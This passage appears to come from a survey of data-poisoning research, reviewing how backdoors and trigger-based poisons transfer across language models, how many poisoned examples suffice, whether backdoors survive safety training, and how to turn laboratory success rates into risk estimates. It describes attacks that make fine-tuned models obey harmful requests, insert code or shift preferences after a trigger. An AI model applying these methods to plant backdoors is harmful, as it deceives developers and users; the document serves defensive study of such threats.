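Whether this works depends on the trainer. A forger who copies one artist has perhaps 20 pictures to process, and Hönig and colleagues deliberately chose methods that need little skill, so the extra work is probably too small to deter a forger. A company that scrapes billions of pictures has to find the protected ones or treat them all, and may decide that buying a license is cheaper.

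## Transfer between language models and fine-tuning recipes

Developers of language models also scrape much of their training data from the web, and an attacker can often poison these models without a surrogate. Many poisons are ordinary text in which a cue comes just before the response the attacker wants. Language models learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it, so training on this text makes almost any model more likely to produce the response after the cue. The attacker has to know what kind of text the developer collects, but not the model's architecture or weights.

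Some earlier attacks relied more on a surrogate. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021) wanted a model to judge a text positive whenever it mentioned "James Bond", without putting that name in the poisons, so they used gradients to find other words with the same effect on training. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) optimized the inputs and outputs of their poisons on a much cruder surrogate that ignores word order. With as few as 100 poisons, they could make a fine-tuned model treat a chosen phrase as negative. An attacker willing to include the chosen phrase in the poisons can skip the optimization.

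### One attack on twelve models

The benchmark *PoisonForge* tests how well this kind of attack works without any model standing in for the victim. GPT-4o writes responses that include a planted word, such as a year or a place name, and a smaller model rates how natural they sound. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models from five families on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, varying the kind of word, whether it was always the same word, and whether each poisoned example contained it once or five times. The table shows how often some of the models included the planted word when asked for a poem.

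| Model | Average over 16 versions | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% |

The best version for each model succeeded more than 70% of the time, except on Mistral-7B. But an attacker who can't test the victim model doesn't know which version is best for it, so the average may be a better guide to their success rate.

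Attack success had no consistent relation to model size. After allowing for other differences between runs, the rank correlation between size and success was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. But only two of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and both were from the Qwen family, so this is weak evidence about large models.

The design of the poison and the type of request mattered more. Poisons that mentioned the word five times worked about twice as often as poisons that mentioned it once. Average success was 39% for poems, 22% for stories expanded from a short summary, and 12% for stories built around a list of given facts, which leave the model less freedom.

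An attacker can partly predict how well an attack will work on an unknown model by testing it on other models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether an attack's success would be low, medium or high, and it was right 71% of the time for models it had not seen. For unseen kinds of request, it was right only 48% and 38% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% and 83% when they retrained it on several tasks and included the average request length. They added request length after seeing the first results and had only three kinds of request, so the improvement needs testing on more kinds.

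### A near-constant number of poisons

Ten poisons among 1,000 examples is a larger share than an outsider could add to pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the pretraining data or a fixed number of documents.

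The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained all four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation well. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Using 100, 250 or 500 poisons, with three random seeds for each setting, they trained 72 models in total.

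Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a short trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure whether it did, they compared the perplexity of text the model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity expresses how hard each token is to predict, on average, as a number of equally likely choices. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

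Attacks with 250 poisons raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while attacks with 100 poisons failed. The 250 poisons made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a share about 22 times smaller had a similar effect.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behavior, a switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining the open model Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When these made up a large part of each batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model has to train on them in a certain number of separate steps.

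In fine-tuning experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, learned to answer in German after a trigger. Across the same range of dataset sizes, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

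For the Llama experiments they fitted the curve

success = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisons. According to this curve, 80% success takes about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the curve is a summary of the range they tested and a poor basis for predictions far outside it.

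The largest model in these pretraining tests had 13 billion parameters, and many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) put harmless poisons into the pretraining data of their *Gaperon* models and released the models, so other researchers can study the effects of poisoning in larger runs without paying for the training. The models have up to 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, at least seven times as many as in the largest run by Souly and colleagues.

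### Poisons without an explicit cue

*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that needs no trigger and is meant to change a model's general preferences. The attacker tells Gemma-3-12B to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to ordinary requests, then discards answers that refer to the target and publishes the rest. The attack resembles subliminal learning but transfers between model families much more reliably.

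The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 of these answers and asked each one many versions of a question about its favorites. The table shows how often these models named the target, which models trained on clean data never did.

| Fine-tuned model | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Gemma-4 was the least affected by the Reagan data, even though it is the closest relative of the model that generated the data. Qwen3 responded most strongly to the Reagan data and least strongly to the Catholicism data. An attacker who tested the Reagan attack only on Gemma-4 would have abandoned it, although it works well on other models. An attacker who tested it on Qwen3 would have expected too much from the Catholicism attack. In a test with a larger dataset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan about 80% of the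 time and Catholicism about 65% of the time.

These figures show that the attack can transfer between model families, but they don't reliably rank the models. The researchers tested statistical significance only on pooled results because more training runs would have been too expensive, so some of the figures might change with another random seed.

Model size seemed to matter more in this study than in *PoisonForge*. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on data favoring 30 public figures, and the attack worked for more of the figures on larger models. Comparing models from one family makes it easier to isolate the effect of size, but the trend may not hold in other families.

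It is still unclear why the attack transfers. Models from different families may learn similar associations between a subject and certain ways of writing. Open praise in the data isn't enough to explain the effect. When the researchers produced data by shifting a model's internal numbers toward the target, many of the answers openly praised the target, but the attack usually worked less well.

### Count or percentage

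*Phantom Transfer* also reports a result that seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, then on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The attack was equally strong both times, so in this experiment its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

The stage of training probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Souly and colleagues found that the count mattered in fine-tuning too. A more likely reason is that Souly and colleagues' poisons taught a response to a rare trigger, while the Phantom Transfer data were meant to change the model's preferences in general. The poisons also differ in strength, since a document that ends in hundreds of random tokens gives a strong training signal and a short answer with a faint bias gives a weak one.

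A small calculation shows how the behavior could produce both results. Suppose that in some situation the model gives the attacker's response with probability *p*. In that situation, *m* poisoned examples contain the attacker's response and *c* clean examples contain something else. The training loss is

−*m* ln *p* − *c* ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *c*).

If the attacker wants to change the model's behavior everywhere, nearly all the clean data count toward *c*. The best value of *p* is then 0.4 with 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples, and it is the same with 4,000 and 6,000. If the behavior depends on a rare trigger, no clean example contains the trigger, so *c* is 0 and the best value of *p* is 1 however much clean data there is. The attacker then needs only enough poisons for training to bring *p* close to 1.

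A reader made the same point in a comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), suggesting that clean data "push back" against a broad change but not against a trigger that they never contain.

Another result from the Phantom Transfer experiments fits this explanation. Biased answers to open-ended requests, such as "tell me a story", made a strong poison, while biased answers to narrow factual questions made a weak one. Yet mixing the two worked much better than mixing the strong poison with clean examples. Draganov and colleagues take this to mean that even the narrow answers contain some poison. It could also mean only that the narrow answers weaken the attack less than clean answers do.

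However, the calculation doesn't account for how fast a model learns or for forgetting. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisons at the beginning of fine-tuning, later clean examples gradually removed the backdoor even though they didn't contain the trigger. The evidence that the percentage of poisons matters comes from one model and one target, so it is much narrower than the evidence that the count matters.

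A better test would plant the same preference with and without a trigger and vary the amount of clean data in both cases. Phantom Transfer tested a version with a trigger, in which hints of Reagan in a request made the model favor Catholicism. The training data had 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. The result shows that such a backdoor is possible, but not how its strength changes with the amount of clean data.

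For now, evaluators shouldn't apply the figure of 250 documents to every kind of attack. It is good evidence about simple behaviors with a rare trigger, but it gives no reason to think that 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens could make a model favor a politician in all its answers.

### From one language to another

An attacker may also not know which languages people will use with the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce an earlier attack called TUBA. They report that TUBA's developers poisoned data in only one or two languages, and the backdoor then worked in more than ten others. Its success rate was generally above 90% on BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o.

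Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. Before fine-tuning, they altered 200 of the English or Chinese examples so that the answers mentioned McDonald's, either by inserting the phrase at a random place or by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer around it. They then tested each model in the two languages they hadn't poisoned. The attack had a success rate of 0% in all 24 combinations of model, poisoned language, method and test language.

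Some of these zeros are weak evidence against transfer, because the English poison barely worked even in English, succeeding about 1% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Chinese poisons worked better in Chinese, so their failure in English and French is stronger evidence against transfer. Each test used 300 requests, so a result of zero makes a true success rate above about 1% unlikely.

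Li and colleagues suggest that small models don't connect languages closely enough for the backdoor to spread between them. This fits the original TUBA experiments, in which the attack succeeded more often across languages as BLOOM models grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. But Li and colleagues used simplified conditions and different models, so they didn't isolate the effect of size. Their results show that backdoors don't always transfer between languages, but they don't overturn the earlier success on larger models, so developers of large multilingual models still have reason to test for it.

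### Adapters or full fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model either update all its weights or train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

*W* + *BA*.

If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, *B* is 4,096 × 64 and *A* is 64 × 4,096, so training changes about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many.

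In the *PoisonForge* experiments, this choice made a huge difference:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.1% | 40.3% |

The paper attributes the gap to full fine-tuning diluting the poison's effect across many more weights. However, the learning rate was also ten times higher for LoRA (0.0001 instead of 0.00001). Developers often use higher rates for adapters, so the gap may be realistic, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from the adapter rather than the learning rate.

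Li and colleagues found the opposite when they tried to plant a backdoor in models that carry out tasks on a computer. They report that LoRA didn't work on their models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so they switched to full fine-tuning, but they give no figures for the failed attempts. When half the training examples were poisoned, the fully fine-tuned models took the malicious action on every triggered request, but most of them also took it on most requests without the trigger. When 17% of the examples were poisoned, the success rate on triggered requests ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the model.

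Another of their attacks shows that full fine-tuning gives no general protection. They poisoned 1% of a dataset of 52,000 examples to make models insert a line of code into answers about the programming language Python. After full fine-tuning, the models inserted the line in 65% to 72% of those answers. This attack used about 520 poisoned examples, compared with ten in the PoisonForge tests, which may explain some of the difference in results.

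Attack success can also depend on which part of the text the developer trains the model on. Some developers calculate the loss only on the responses, and others include the requests. In the PoisonForge tests with LoRA, including the requests cut average attack success from 39% to 18%. Success fell only from 34% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, but from 37% to 4% on Qwen-2-7B. An attacker is unlikely to know this setting, and a developer can change it without changing the data.

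### Learning rate, repetition and order

Souly and colleagues varied only the learning rate when fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples. The attack needed 20 poisons to reach 80% success at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. A lower rate makes each training step smaller, so the model needs more steps on poisoned examples. But the number of poisons grew only 4.5 times, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of poisons doesn't reliably measure an attack's strength. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more poisons at lower rates.

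GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues couldn't explain the difference because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning. For the same reason, an outside attacker would struggle to predict how many poisoned examples to send.

Training on the same examples more than once makes reported poison counts harder to compare. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues trained on each example once. The PoisonForge models trained for six epochs, so the ten poisons appeared 60 times in total during each model's training. The Phantom Transfer models usually trained for two epochs. Six passes over ten poisons may not have the same effect as one pass over 60 different ones. A fair comparison would vary the number of epochs while keeping the poisons and the learning rate fixed.

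The order of the data can also determine whether an attack works. Poisons placed at the end of fine-tuning worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant. They did much worse when the rate fell steadily toward zero, as it does in many training recipes. The backdoor was strongest when the poisons were spread evenly through the data. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an attacker who can't control the order often gets the most favorable order anyway.

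### Later training

A poison from pretraining or early fine-tuning also has to survive whatever the developer does next. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made Pythia switch to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poisons, even though every mixture had succeeded almost perfectly at first. An attack's success rate right after poisoning therefore doesn't show how long the backdoor will last.

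Souly and colleagues also tried a simple form of safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost nothing in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, where about 100 examples were enough. But these examples taught the opposite of the attacker's chosen behavior, which a real developer wouldn't know. Souly and colleagues say they have not tested whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

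Studies have found mixed results on whether backdoors survive further training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived later fine-tuning, while most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Anthropic's models during fine-tuning and found that they survived standard safety training, especially in larger models.

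Li and colleagues show how much the outcome can depend on the model. They fine-tuned five models on 440 examples, 20 of which taught the model to obey harmful requests that followed a quotation in the style of Shakespeare. Then they trained the models on 50 refusals of harmful requests. The table shows how often the quotation made each model obey before and after the training on refusals.

| Model | Before | After |
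|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 84% | 86% |
| Llama-3B | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen-4B | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 56% | 6% |

The refusals removed the backdoor almost completely from one model and failed on the other four. The drop in that one model, from 56% to 6%, is much too large to be chance. Li and colleagues say that the extra training strengthened some of the backdoors, but with only 50 test requests, increases of 2 to 8 points could be chance.

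The result for Llama-3B needs a different reading because, after the refusal training, the model also stopped refusing harmful requests that had no trigger. The success rate on those requests rose from 10% to 100%, so the trigger no longer made any difference and the model had lost its safety behavior altogether. The researchers also counted any answer without certain refusal words as a success, even if it was useless.

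Souly and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used supervised examples for safety training, in which the model learns to copy a given answer. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people or other models prefer. Hubinger and colleagues included it in their tests, but Phantom Transfer did not, and it isn't part of the PoisonForge recipe. The success rates in the last two papers therefore apply to models immediately after supervised fine-tuning, and a developer who then uses reinforcement learning would have to repeat the tests on the finished model.

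## Turning a laboratory success rate into an estimate of risk

Many published success rates come from tests in which the attacker knew the victim's data, architecture and training recipe. Researchers disagree about how useful such tests are, partly because some want to know whether a defense works and others how likely a real attack is to succeed.

### The case against full-knowledge tests

Cinà and colleagues accept that full-knowledge tests show designers how a system behaves in the worst case, but say that the effect of these attacks on production systems remains unknown. They object in particular to experiments in which the attacker controls almost the whole training set, because they find it unsurprising that such attacks work. They advise researchers to limit what the attacker knows and how much data the attacker can alter, and to test attacks on real applications whose operators may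 use defenses.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual assumptions with practice by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible and 6.6% said it was public. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers used for comparison, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of the respondents got that share of their data from public sources.

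The survey doesn't show how many systems an outsider could poison. Someone who can't open a company's training set may still be able to write to a website that the company scrapes, though no single attacker controls all of a company's public sources. About 42% of the respondents with inaccessible data used at least some public data, but about a fifth of respondents skipped that question. Almost half of the respondents also fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker might have the starting weights even where the data are private. Grosse is also an author of the survey by Cinà and colleagues, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent.

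In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that attackers can manipulate a language model's training data "often unjustified". They point out that developers filter the web text they collect and supervise the creation of later training data, and that later training stages can dilute a poison. Their objection concerns access to the data more than knowledge of the model, since most of the attacks they list already assume no access to the model. It is weaker for pretraining than for later stages, because filters for unsafe or low-quality text won't necessarily catch a poison that looks like ordinary text, and He and colleagues themselves name web crawling as a realistic way to introduce one. The evidence on dilution is mixed, since some backdoors have survived safety training.

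### Why others still want them

*Kerckhoffs' principle* is an old security rule that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses against evasion, applies it to machine learning. A defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't follow. The guide allows defenders to keep a value secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

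By this standard, the random seed is a good secret, because a trainer can pick a new one for every run. The marketplace's archive of 40,000 photographs is a poor one, because the company can't replace it after a leak. An engineer's blog post can be enough to reveal an architecture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defenses against evasion, recommends that tests give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. A poisoner usually can't query the victim's model, because it hasn't been trained yet.

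Attacks also improve, so a training step that seems protective may stop working once attackers plan for it. When Geiping and colleagues made poisons without allowing for random crops and flips, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on victims that trained without crops and flips, but only 32.5% of the time on victims that used them. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while making the poisons, success on the second group rose to 91%. Each figure comes from only ten sets of poisons, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In another of their tests, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18, while their own attack, published five months later, succeeded 90% of the time.

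How much knowledge a developer should assume an attacker has depends on the decision. A developer testing whether a defense works should assume the attacker knows the data, the model and the defense. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing poisoning, compared with other threats, needs to know what a likely attacker could achieve. Suciu and colleagues warn that overestimating the attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real applications.

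The possibility of a leak belongs in the risk estimate too. In the StingRay experiments on the malware detector, success was 50% with full knowledge and 3% when the attacker had a fifth of the features. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the full feature list and everything else leaks, the expected success rate is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 3% = 7.7%.

This is far below the worst case but more than twice the rate without a leak. The developer has to estimate the 10% probability of a leak by assessing the company's own security, because the principle that secrets leak doesn't provide a number.

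### When full knowledge doesn't give an upper bound

Full-knowledge tests may not give an upper bound on the damage, although this is the usual defense of them, because the attacker in a test uses one particular method and a better one might do more harm. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes this point about evasion, where a test with any fixed attack is only a proxy for the true worst case.

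The same problem affects poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues report success rates on TinyImageNet of 14% for Convex Polytope, 49% for feature collision and 100% for Bullseye Polytope when the attacker has the victim's frozen feature extractor. An evaluator who tried only Convex Polytope would have called 14% the worst case. Optimization can also get stuck, which is why some surrogate attacks on simple classifiers did more damage than white-box ones.

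A simple attack may beat an optimized one if the attacker can do something the experiment didn't allow. Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker without restrictions could just add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. They don't measure how well this works, but it requires no knowledge of the model. A full-knowledge test with correctly labeled poisons therefore gives no upper bound on the success rate of an attacker who controls labels.

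A mathematical certificate can give a real bound by proving that no permitted change to the data would succeed, but only if its assumptions hold. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, for example, assumes that the training examples keep the same order and batches before and after poisoning.

### Averaging over unknown architectures

Suppose an attacker has built poisons with Witches' Brew on one ResNet-18 and thinks the victim model has one of three architectures. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues gives the attack's success rate on each architecture, and the attacker estimates how likely the victim is to have each one.

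| Victim's architecture | Attacker's probability | Published success rate | Probability × success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 45% | 9.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.3 | 25% | 7.5% |
| VGG11 | 0.5 | 8% | 4.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 20.5% |

The expected success rate is 20.5%, less than half the rate for the architecture the attacker prepared for. It depends heavily on the probability assigned to each architecture. If the attacker gave ResNet-18 a probability of 0.5 and VGG11 0.2, the expected rate would be 31.6%. Sampling error matters less, because the standard error of the 20.5% is about 2 points with 100 trials per architecture.

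Now suppose the attacker makes ten attempts, each on a different target. If each attempt faces a different victim, whose architecture is an independent draw from the same three, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.205)¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

But if all ten targets go to the same model, the attempts share one unknown architecture. The attacker then has to work out the chance that all ten fail for each architecture and average the results:

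1 − (0.2 × 0.55¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.75¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.92¹⁰) ≈ 77%.

At least one attempt is almost certain to succeed if the victim is a ResNet-18 (99.7%), but the chance is only 57% if it is a VGG11. The expected number of successes is about two in both calculations. With a shared architecture, the attempts are more likely to succeed or fail together.

The 77% is calculated as if outcomes were independent once the architecture is known. An unfamiliar training recipe would break this assumption because all ten attempts would share it, and would lower the chance of at least one success even if the average success rate stayed the same. Ten attempts on the same target could also be much less likely to produce a success than ten on different targets. If the attack always works on 20.5% of targets and never works on the rest, repeating it on one target does not raise the chance of success.

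The calculation also assumes that the ten sets of poisons don't interfere with one another. That is doubtful, because the published rates come from attacks that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 for a single target. Ten such attacks would poison 10% of the data, which would be easier to notice and might change how the model learns. If the attacker split a 1% budget ten ways, each attack would probably be weaker.

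A better attack also raises the estimate. With the original probabilities, Geiping and colleagues' results give an expected success rate of 23.8% for a single ResNet-18 surrogate and 38.7% for their mixed ensemble. That ensemble contained all three architectures, so only an attacker whose list of possible architectures includes the victim's would get this improvement.

### From expected success to risk

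The 20.5% accounts only for the unknown architecture. The attacker in the benchmark still had the victim's clean images and the exact target image. Multiplying the 20.5% by the drop that another study found for each missing item would be unreliable, because the drops vary too much between attacks. Mirroring the target cut feature collision's success rate to about a thirteenth, but Convex Polytope's only to a little under half. These drops would turn the 20.5% into 1.6% or 9.3%, and neither drop was measured on Witches' Brew. The effect of withholding one item may also depend on whether another is withheld. Until someone tests the attack with all these items withheld together, a range is a better estimate than a single figure.

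An average success rate may also be wrong for the attacker's particular target. Xu and colleagues argue that evaluators should report success on the hardest targets, because an average over random ones hides how weak an attack can be. For a risk estimate, the best reference group is targets similar to the one under threat. Besides their score based on correct predictions, they propose one that doesn't require the true label: the share of predictions, across many clean training runs and epochs, that go to the most common label. A high share suggests that the target is hard to poison. The marketplace could calculate this score for the knife photograph, but it would have to guess that an attacker would target that photograph.

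The success rate also starts from the point where the poison is already in the training set. For one possible attack, the chance of harm is roughly

(chance that someone tries) × (chance that the poison gets in) × (chance that it works).

If the marketplace thinks there is a 30% chance that a seller tries this in a given year, that half of such poisons would get past its moderators, and that 20.5% of those would work, the result is about 3% a year. The first two inputs are invented for this example, and the 20.5% comes from a different kind of system. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, since a stronger poison may be easier to detect. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers weigh benefits against costs, so the 30% should fall as the attack gets more expensive. The marketplace can then multiply the result by the harm from one banned knife on its site,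 which is probably small compared with the harm from a luggage scanner missing a weapon.

### A short reporting form

Readers can make such estimates only if papers report what the attacker knew and could change. A general term like "limited knowledge" isn't enough. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, and is unaware only of the defense. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) is clearer. Its attacker can change labels in the clean training data and knows what family of models the victim will choose from, but not the training procedure, the loss function or the weights.

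Suciu and colleagues suggest questions that help fill in the details of a knowledge sheet, such as whether the attacker can read exact feature values and whether the available examples are enough to train a good surrogate. The form below puts those details next to the test results. The last column shows the entries for Witches' Brew as tested in the benchmark.

| Item | What to report | Witches' Brew in the benchmark |
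|---|---|---|
| Known | Everything the attacker had, including any knowledge of defenses | The victim's clean images, the exact target, one ResNet-18 |
| Withheld | Everything the attacker had to guess or replace | The victim's random starting weights; the architecture of two victims |
| Held-out architectures | Success on each family missing from the surrogates | 25% on MobileNetV2, 8% on VGG11 |
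| Held-out recipes | Success under training settings the attacker didn't plan for | No separate result; one common recipe |
| Seeds | Number of victims trained on each set of poisons | One for each architecture |
| Target variants | Success on new views or wordings | No result; exact image only |
| Trials | Number of targets, sets of poisons and training runs | 100 sets of poisons, each tested once on each architecture |
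| Success without poison | How often clean models already give the attacker's label | No figure in the results table |

The last row should count only predictions of the label the attacker wants, because a clean model that mistakes a frog for a deer doesn't help an attacker who wants the frog classified as a ship. This restriction matters most for targets that clean models often misclassify.
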